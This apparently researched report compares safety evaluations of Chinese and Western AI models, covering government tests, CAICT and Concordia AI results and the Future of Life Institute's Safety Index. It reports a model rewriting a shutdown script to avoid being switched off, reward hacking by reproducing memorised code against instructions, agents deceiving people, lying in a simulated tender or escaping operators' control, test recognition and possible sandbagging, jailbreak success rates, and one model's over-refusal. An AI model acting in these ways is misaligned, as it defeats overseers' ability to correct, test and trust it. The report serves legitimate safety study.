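CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking two months later covered four languages. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. In English, it agreed with 7%, and it was also relatively uncensored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions between the two tests, so they do not show whether censorship rose or fell overall.

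The difference in censorship between languages is expected under Chinese law, since the content rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. An English-speaking tester may therefore see little of the censorship that a Chinese-speaking user encounters. Censorship is a defect in a source of information, but it is not evidence of whether a model can help with an attack, so it does not belong in an overall judgement about severe risks.

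### Right answers by forbidden means

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model relied partly on code it reconstructed from memory. The test's rules allowed this, but a model that remembers a program and its later repair can point to the flaw without discovering it, so the success rate may overstate GLM-5.3's skill on unfamiliar software.

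In a separate test, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and reached correct answers, so a tester who checked only the answers would have missed the violation. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which DeepSeek's engineers also saw in their training runs.

The result fills part of the gap left by DeepSeek's disclosures, because it concerns a finished model running outside its developer's servers. Copying remembered code against instructions is much less serious than deceiving an operator about something important, and the model may just be bad at distinguishing what it remembers from what it works out. Irregular recommends that organisations check whether a model obeys restrictions, as well as whether it succeeds, before giving it more access.

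This problem is not unique to China. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. In September, a Reuters investigation identified at least 20 studies and tests in which agents running on Chinese models had deceived people, hidden failures or tried to get round restrictions. Some American companies' agents had escaped their operators' control, but Reuters found no evidence that these agents had done so. Alibaba's ROME agent came fairly close to escaping control when it started mining cryptocurrency by itself.

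### How fair the comparisons are

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure hacking ability in the Kimi K3 test. CAISI did the same with GLM-5.2, then switched them back on for its tests of refusals. A filter that blocks an exploit would hide whether the model could have written it, but a test of refusals should use the version the public gets.

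The American scores on ExploitBench come from versions that ordinary customers cannot use. A criminal with an account at an American company would face filters and might get less help than the score implies, while one with Kimi K3 could use nearly all of its ability. For criminals, the practical gap between American and Chinese models is therefore smaller than the measured one, and the Chinese models could even be more useful.

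The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also does not name the "most cyber-capable" American models. These models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, well above the 57.2% that CAISI had published for Mythos Preview two weeks earlier. The group may have included newer models, or the testers may have used a more generous set-up. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 also differed between the two publications, at 21.4% and about 24%, so small differences between scores from different reports mean little.

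Both government evaluators answer to politicians. CAISI's work on Chinese models follows from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which requires it to study "adversary" AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results by saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests there may be a political agenda and notes that the independent Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap between the two countries in spring 2026, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

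Lutnick's language is a good reason to rely on CAISI's numbers rather than its press releases. The numbers show little sign of bias. CAISI praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores first, to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly. UK AISI's similar estimates add only a little support, because the two bodies work closely together.

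Some testing choices may have made the Chinese models look weaker than they are. UK AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best from each open-weight model and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI left the trained refusals in place on all the models in its GLM-5.2 test. Someone who removed those refusals could get more harmful help than CAISI did, so its safeguard results are a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

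The four-month lag applies only to hacking. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any other ability from its results. A model's lag can vary by ability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall, and a model's lag in biology could be longer or shorter than either.

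## What Chinese evaluators found

China has no close counterpart to UK AISI or CAISI. CnAISDA, the network that issued the revised industry commitments in 2025, is China's official partner for foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, June 2025) said that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Other organisations, some with state backing, do that testing.

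### Who runs the tests

The assessors who test chatbots before public release have legal authority, but they test mainly for content and the results stay private. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has no such authority and works with the AI Industry Alliance to persuade companies to take part in its safety tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the 2026 round. Companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and then it issues certificates and publicises the results.

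Concordia AI has no official authority. It runs a public monitoring platform that covers models from 15 developers in China and the West, apparently without requiring the developers to sign up. It also does commissioned work, including for DeepSeek. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models against its own framework, and in its first round it found none that had crossed a red line.

Outsiders can test a released model without permission, but only the developer can give them access before release or explain what went into the training data. Evaluators therefore need the developer's cooperation to influence a release, though they can often inform the public without it.

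### CAICT's test of 15 coding models

CAICT's most informative misuse results come from a July 2025 test of 15 open-weight coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT published the full results that November. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, the lowest risk level on its scale.

The tests covered both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. A low grade alone therefore does not show whether a model writes unreliable programs or writes harmful ones on request. The misuse results, which AI Safety in China summarised, are easier to interpret.

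| Task | What the user does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Describes a program in ordinary language | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Code to code | Supplies code and asks for a new version | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Supplies code and asks what it does | Some errors, with less potential for misuse |

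The result in the first row is the most worrying because the users were not experts. Most of the working attack code apparently still needed changes before it could do real harm, so users who could program had an advantage. When testers used more advanced prompts to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

These percentages depend on both how often a model refuses and how well it codes. A model that complies but writes a program that crashes has also failed to produce working malware. As coding models improve, such failures become rarer, so a developer that leaves its safeguards unchanged would see its model produce more working attack code. The models of July 2025 were much weaker programmers than those of late 2026, so the old figures are a poor guide to how much attack code a new model would write.

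In late 2025, a group from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested seven frontier models on more realistic attacks. Their benchmark, PACEbench, uses networks of several machines, some with real defences. The models could exploit some individual flaws but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is now out of date, because Kimi K3 carried out a complete attack on a simulated network in July 2026, although that network had no active defenders.

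### Results without names

CAICT seldom reveals which model got which result, possibly because it relies on companies to volunteer for tests and a bad result published under a company's name could deter them. It has not explained the practice in its published findings. The certificates, by contrast, encourage companies to take part because they can show good results to their customers.

Anonymity makes the results much less useful. A business choosing between Qwen and GLM can't tell which two models were high-risk, and outsiders can't check whether the developer fixed them. The totals do show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were at medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models were and only six came from DeepSeek and Zhipu. This doesn't show that Alibaba's models were riskier than the others, because Alibaba supplied most of the models tested.

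CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to provoke it, according to ChinAI. Without the starting rate, it is unclear how serious this is, because a tripling could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

CAICT named DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the payments company Ant Group. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and 6% of these passages involved sensitive subjects. CAICT called this a new kind of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer will miss sensitive content in the reasoning, which users can also read.

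Researchers at Peking University found that some prompts could make R1 reason without end, including one about the distance between two paths in a tree (in the computer science sense) and others made of random characters. An attacker could use such prompts to tie up expensive computers, though limiting the length of answers would reduce the damage.

### AI Safety Benchmark 2.0

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 with tests of content safety, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. During 2025, its published results narrowed to coding models and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. On 10 February 2026 it released version 2.0, which added three areas:

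- **Frontier safety:** self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
- **Safety in particular industries:** for example energy, finance and transport.
- **Agents:** the agents themselves and the platforms that run them.

The first area is a change of direction for CAICT. In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and on that basis gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority. The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which surprised AI Safety in China because CAICT's president had publicly called them important. The new benchmark can cover all of these risks.

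The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on devices such as phones. The agents seldom produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This finding is useful because an agent can write polite, harmless messages while deleting the wrong files.

CAICT announced tests for the first half of 2026 of products including coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and security agents. According to AI Safety in China, these tests covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would run the rest. A company could therefore earn a CAICT safety certificate in 2026 without having its model tested for deception.

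CAICT's methods may still become more important than its certificates. In March 2026 the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it, and CAICT's Wei Kai is a vice-chair. At the first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The people who design China's voluntary frontier tests are now helping to write its national standards. Those standards would be the most direct way to make such tests a normal part of releasing a model.

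### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI names the models in its published results. It launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025, covering cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well the model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests. It combines the two scores into a risk index that rises with capability and falls with safety.

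A simple comparison, which Concordia AI calls the risk Pareto frontier, shows how the two scores work together. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose that three models have these scores in biology:

| Model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | Yes: nothing is more capable |
| B | 60 | 50 | Yes: the only more capable model, A, is safer |
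| C | 55 | 65 | No: B is more capable and less safe |

Model A has better safeguards than Model B but would be more useful to an attacker who got past them. Which model is more dangerous depends on the attacker, but in a single index the answer depends on the weight given to each score. Most of the models on the real frontier in 2025 were reasoning models, which had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores.

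*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the report, states that the highest risk index of any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control over the year to the third quarter of 2025. These figures track the highest index recorded so far, which cannot fall and which rises if one developer releases an unusually risky model, even if every other developer has improved.

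The trends for individual model families were more varied:

- **OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude** stayed at a low risk in all four areas.
- **DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax** rose early and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.
- **Tencent's Hunyuan** rose steeply for biology.
- **xAI's Grok** rose sharply for loss of control.

The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax fell even though AI models were generally becoming more capable that year. Better safeguards probably explain at least some of the fall, which would mean that Chinese developers were improving their models' refusals well before most of them said much about it publicly.

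The safeguards of most models were still weak. The next table covers all the models in the report, Chinese and Western.

| Test | What it measures | Models that did well | Models that did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% refused over 80% of questions | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
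| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology tests give quite different results for the same models, so a developer that reported only SciKnowEval would look considerably better. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks. Concordia AI includes honesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misstate its abilities or intentions.

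#### The 2026 updates

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter, while safety related to loss of control stagnated.

This pattern is plausible because it is easier to collect examples of dangerous requests and train a model to refuse them than to collect examples of a model quietly working against its operator. The good results on dangerous requests are less reassuring for open-weight models, because skilled users can remove trained refusals.

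Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with increases of 17% to 50% during the previous year, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The models had certainly become more capable, but the new version came out between the two sets of figures, and a change in scoring could account for part of the rise. The August figures are therefore better for comparing models than for judging how fast the danger has grown. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 two days after the August announcement, so it is unlikely to have been among the models that crossed the threshold.

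### The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned

The most thorough Chinese test of a single model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. It examines the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and compares it with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

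DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI but had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests, and it could not review, revise or veto the findings. They agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. These are good terms, but Concordia AI presumably hopes for more commissions, which is a reason for some caution. It did, however, publish several results unfavourable to DeepSeek.

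This is also a change for DeepSeek, which had published no results on biological weapons. It now has tests that cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers together. In September, SemiAnalysis had not found such tests at any major Chinese developer. But an outside organisation ran DeepSeek's tests and published the results more than three months after the date in the model's name.

#### What the model could do

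V4 Pro was less capable than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. In cyberattacks, it could help a user find and exploit flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself.

In biology, the model beat human baselines on some benchmarks. Concordia AI judged that it might help people who lack the relevant knowledge with some tasks, such as troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Benchmarks measure knowledge rather than practical help with a weapon, but the result shows that a model can trail its competitors and still provide knowledge that many people who might misuse it lack.

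V4 Pro showed extensive chemistry knowledge but was not the strongest model in the test. It was worse than its predecessor at covert manipulation because people could spot its attempts more easily. It was also much less likely than its predecessor to try to persuade people on harmful topics, but still clearly more likely to do so than the other models.

#### How well the safeguards held

Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails, the protections that an operator adds around a model. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

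V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models when it ran with guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them, as in a bare downloaded copy.

The model had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. But when it could avoid being switched off by rewriting a shutdown script, it did so in 40% of tests without guardrails and 12% of tests with them. A model that sometimes avoids shutdown but can barely copy itself or hide its actions is not very dangerous yet. However, developers are working hard to improve the abilities it lacks, and Concordia AI's quarterly results suggest that safety in this area is not improving with them.

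These shutdown figures may be unreliable because V4 Pro often recognised that it was in a test, including on the benchmark that measures resistance to shutdown.

### Models that recognise a test

In June 2026, a laboratory called Neo Research found evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a safety test, in Chinese models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months.

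One way to measure it is to look for such remarks in a model's reasoning, but this misses a model that recognises the test without mentioning it. Another is to show a model many conversations and ask which are tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study that did this with 1,000 conversations, scoring the guesses on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on conversations involving agents. All the models guessed "test" too often, so a model may call its situation a test without having worked out that it is one.

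Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the research and cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Another study found that recognising a test and acting on that knowledge are separate abilities. However, the review also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

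#### The effect on test results

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 shutdown tests. The model recognises 50 of them as tests and behaves well each time, but it rewrites the shutdown script in ten of the other 50. The evaluator reports a 10% rate, but the rate in real use could be nearer 20% because real users' tasks do not look like tests.

The error can also go the other way. A model that takes the scenario for a game may rewrite the script because that seems to be the point. V4 Pro's 40% could be too low or too high, so Concordia AI itself advises care in interpreting such results. The same doubt applies to an experiment described in The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, in which agents built on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender, then kept lying when told to try again.

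In tests of ability, a model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score is less reliable, because a model could deliberately underperform. Anthropic raised this possibility about its own models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Nothing in Concordia AI's summary suggests that V4 Pro deliberately underperformed, and the evaluators checked their logs for refusals that could distort its scores. But they found that it tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems the normal way, which would make it look more capable than it is.

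Open weights offer a partial solution to the problem of models behaving differently in tests. In one experiment covered by the 2026 review, researchers trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Anyone with the weights of a Chinese model could try the same method on it. Concordia AI could not, because it tested V4 Pro only through an API.

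### Whether the results have changed a release

There is no public sign that a result from CAICT or Concordia AI has delayed, limited or stopped the release of a model. The timing alone makes such an effect unlikely. The 15 coding models CAICT tested were already open, Concordia AI's platform monitors models after release, and the assessment of V4 Pro came out long after people had started using the model. Developers' own safety results usually come after release too. The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases, and that only nine had them by launch.

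The tests may have influenced later versions. V4 Pro became substantially safer between April and August, and DeepSeek could have used outside findings to improve it, but the company has not said that it did. Evaluators could also influence a model by sharing their results privately with the developer before release, and outsiders would not see that effect.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to link test results to decisions about developing and releasing models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University want a permanent centre, run with industry, safety experts and regulators, to assess the risks of open-source models. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would give the central government the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of an extremely dangerous system, under strict conditions. Neither proposal has been adopted, so a developer can still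 release a model that gets a bad result from CAICT or Concordia AI.

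## How Chinese and Western developers compare

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year, grades Chinese and Western developers on the same scale. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, no company scored above a C+, and no Chinese company scored above a D-.

### How the index works

The institute picked nine companies, mainly by their rank on the Arena leaderboard of AI models on 11 April 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in frontier research. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains.

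| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures, reduces and governs severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling systems as capable as people or more so |
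| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on regulation |

Seven outside experts grade the companies, including one who works in China, Yi Zeng of Renmin University. Each reviewer grades the domains they know best and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. In Winter 2025, Zhipu's domain scores were 1.50, 1.00, 0.88, 0.33, 1.08 and 1.92, which average 1.12, a D.

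### The grades

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) |

The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74 in summer 2026, close to the 0.77 average for three of the Western companies. The other three Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, averaged 2.32. The large gap is therefore between these three leading developers and everyone else. A French company and an American one failed, as DeepSeek did.

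Small differences in the scores mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and Zhipu leads Alibaba by 0.01. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The next table shows how the Chinese companies' grades changed in each domain, with two American companies' summer grades for comparison.

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta, summer | Anthropic, summer |
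|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ → F | D → F | D → F | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D → C- | D+ → C- | D+ → D- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- → D- | F → D- | F → F | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F → F | F → F | F → F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | C- → D | D+ → D | C- → D- | D+ | B+ |

#### Risk assessment

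The three Fs here reflect how little the companies had published. Zhipu's GLM-5 report included a score of 43.2% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, but the institute did not count it because Zhipu presented it as a measure of ability and did not assess the risk. The institute also found no public programme for paying outsiders to find flaws at any of the three companies. OpenAI, by contrast, was offering $25,000 for a jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of a set of biology questions.

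The leading Western developers also had gaps in their safety practices. None of the nine companies had run a trial on its current flagship model to measure how much it helps people do something dangerous. None had paid for an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many OpenAI employees had begun using it.

#### Current harms

Zhipu and Alibaba did best in this domain, which is graded partly on how models behave. Each got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table gives the four sets of benchmark results that the reviewers saw. HELM Safety covers subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies, and TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy, fairness and similar qualities. A lower score is better on the dashboard of the Center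 for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
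| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Alibaba's model had the best score on HELM Safety and Zhipu's had the best on AIR-Bench, so Chinese models do not all perform poorly on safety tests. But Zhipu's model, GLM-5.1, also had by far the lowest score (0.46) on the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model stays helpful while avoiding harm, so it may refuse too many harmless requests.

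One test on the dashboard is more relevant to severe risks and consists of expert virology questions that a model should refuse. Lower scores are better, and the three Chinese models scored between 98 and 100, which implies that they refused almost none of the questions. Google's model did as badly, at 99.5, while Anthropic's scored 42.3. On another test, which pressures models to lie, Zhipu's model did slightly better than Anthropic's.

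The Chinese companies' lead over Meta in this domain is weak evidence about the models themselves. The institute had no results for Meta's flagship model on any of the four sets of benchmarks. Meta received a D- largely because of its record on children's safety, including a New Mexico jury verdict that led to $375 million in penalties. One reviewer also warned that passing such benchmarks shows only "basic functionality".

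#### The other four domains

Zhipu and Alibaba had no safety frameworks and got a D- in that domain. Reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing voluntary commitments, although one reviewer called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference". All three Chinese companies got an F for existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The highest grade in that domain was a D+.

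Alibaba's D- for governance is slightly better than the other two companies' Fs. The Future of Life Institute had noted in the winter edition that Alibaba's code of ethics gives employees channels for raising concerns. The summer reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower at the company, though the case concerned a sexual assault rather than AI.

### Why the Chinese scores fell

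DeepSeek lost 0.55 points between the two editions, Zhipu 0.24 and Alibaba 0.11. Part of the fall is probably because the reviewers considered different models. In winter, DeepSeek's flagship was R1, which had a published safety report. By summer it was V4, for which the institute found no dangerous-capability tests.

Zhipu's lower grade for risk assessment is easier to explain. In winter, reviewers praised the company for letting outside evaluators publish uncensored results and for having outsiders test its model before its own staff used it widely. In the summer survey, Zhipu said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release, so the practice had apparently lapsed with the newer model.

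The institute also changed the index, adding indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current-harms domain. The first covers a DeepSeek database that researchers found open to anyone on the internet, with over a million records including users' conversations. The second covers American allegations that all three Chinese companies support China's military, which Zhipu and Alibaba deny. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the evidence sheets now describe recent American state laws, which may have raised the panel's expectations.

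Although some things got worse, Zhipu's model scored higher than all the others on AIR-Bench, which covers operational risks and harmful content. Six months earlier, in winter, the institute had urged Zhipu to do much better on safety benchmarks, including tests of these two areas.

### What the index measures badly

The index mostly measures what companies disclose. The institute says that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. The grades are therefore better evidence of what the public can verify than of how much safety work a company does internally.

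The survey lets companies fill some of these gaps by describing work they have not published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered it, but of the three Chinese companies, only Zhipu did. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Answering did not guarantee a good grade, since Zhipu still got an F in two of the domains the survey covers most closely.

Some indicators fit Western companies better. One is whether a company reports to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and China is not a G7 member. Another concerns the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing its October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. All of these indicators are in the information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score, so they cannot explain most of the gap.

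The index also leaves out Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu, so claims about Chinese developers based on it apply to only three companies. Moonshot might have done better than those three on risk assessment, since it had published red-teaming results for Kimi K2.

The evidence predates an unusually busy period. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 on 10 September, ByteDance's new safety department on 15 October and Moonshot's limits on Kimi's hacking ability on 29 October. In November, Concordia AI published the assessment DeepSeek had commissioned.

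The next edition may raise some grades, but a gain in one domain raises the overall score by only a sixth as much. If DeepSeek's risk-assessment score rose from 0 to 2.0, a C, its overall score would rise by 0.33, from 0.47 to 0.80, a D-. Zhipu would need a total of 2.64 more points across its domains to catch up with Meta.

### Other comparisons

Concordia AI, which also publishes the annual *State of AI Safety in China* report, compares models directly through its risk monitor. The monitor's 2025 results match the index on which developers are at the top, but they don't support a simple ranking by country, because DeepSeek's and Alibaba's risk scores mostly fell while xAI's score for loss of control rose.

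The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes Chinese policy more favourably. According to the state newspaper China Daily, it highlights the second version of TC260's governance framework and the commitments of the 17 companies in the AIIA. It also says that Chinese open-weight models had in some cases narrowed the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year. The emphasis differs partly because a survey of policy can credit a government for publishing guidance, whereas the index assesses what individual companies have done.

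### The "Western lens" reply

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders objected to such comparisons. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reports their argument that Chinese companies reduce AI risks in their own way and shouldn't be judged through a Western lens. They stressed cultural context. The latest index then was the Winter 2025 edition, so they could not have been responding to the lower summer grades.

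The reply reasonably answers criticism of missing voluntary documents. Chinese regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover for breaking the rules, suspend its service or revoke its licence. The institute says the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect these different expectations. Chinese law has also produced some better practices. All three Chinese companies must label AI-generated text, while Google was the only Western company in the index with a working text watermark. The winter reviewers praised the labelling rules and China's mandatory incident reports.

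Differences in outlook lie behind the argument. A contributor to DigiChina's forum pointed to an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech at the World AI Conference. The essay suggested a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power. Western debates focus more on the danger that a superintelligent system could destroy humanity. A developer that takes the broader view might reasonably spend more effort on how people depend on chatbots.

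The institute has already made some allowance for the Chinese context by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. It says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". The grades therefore include some credit for obeying Chinese rules, and would probably be lower without it.

The reply is weakest for dangerous-capability tests. No binding national rule in China required them when the institute collected its evidence, so the companies cannot say they did this work for the regulator instead. Official Chinese guidance does recommend some of it. The second version of TC260's framework recommends that developers regularly test for loss of control. A draft Shanghai standard lists help with biological or chemical weapons, malicious software, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of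 large models, but its detailed tests cover only cyberattacks. Judged by these Chinese documents, the companies would still have had little testing to show in June 2026.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives a reason not to accept every local definition of safety. It argues that important parts of the Chinese state's approach would count as unsafe in freer societies, because the standards build in the Communist Party's control of information.

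### Western companies' pledges to pause

Leading Western developers have weakened the promises that most distinguished them from Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

Anthropic's change drew the most criticism. It had promised to pause unilaterally, but the third version of its policy says only that it will consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer said that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors release risky models without similar protection. Reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and that Meta had retreated too.

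The companies argue that a pause by one careful developer achieves little if a less careful one carries on. This is a serious point, especially for a company with only a small lead. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause, and the reviewers feared that this would lead to a race to the bottom.

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Their conditions required several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Chinese developers' practices have thus become part of Western companies' reasons for continuing development. The proposals did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

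The retreat narrows the gap between Chinese and Western developers' promises more than the gap between their index grades. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- between the two editions because the framework was still the most detailed. It names a responsible officer and provides for outside reviews, which no rated Chinese company had matched in a published policy. Zhipu has never publicly withdrawn its Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks it cannot reduce, but without thresholds nobody can tell when that promise applies.

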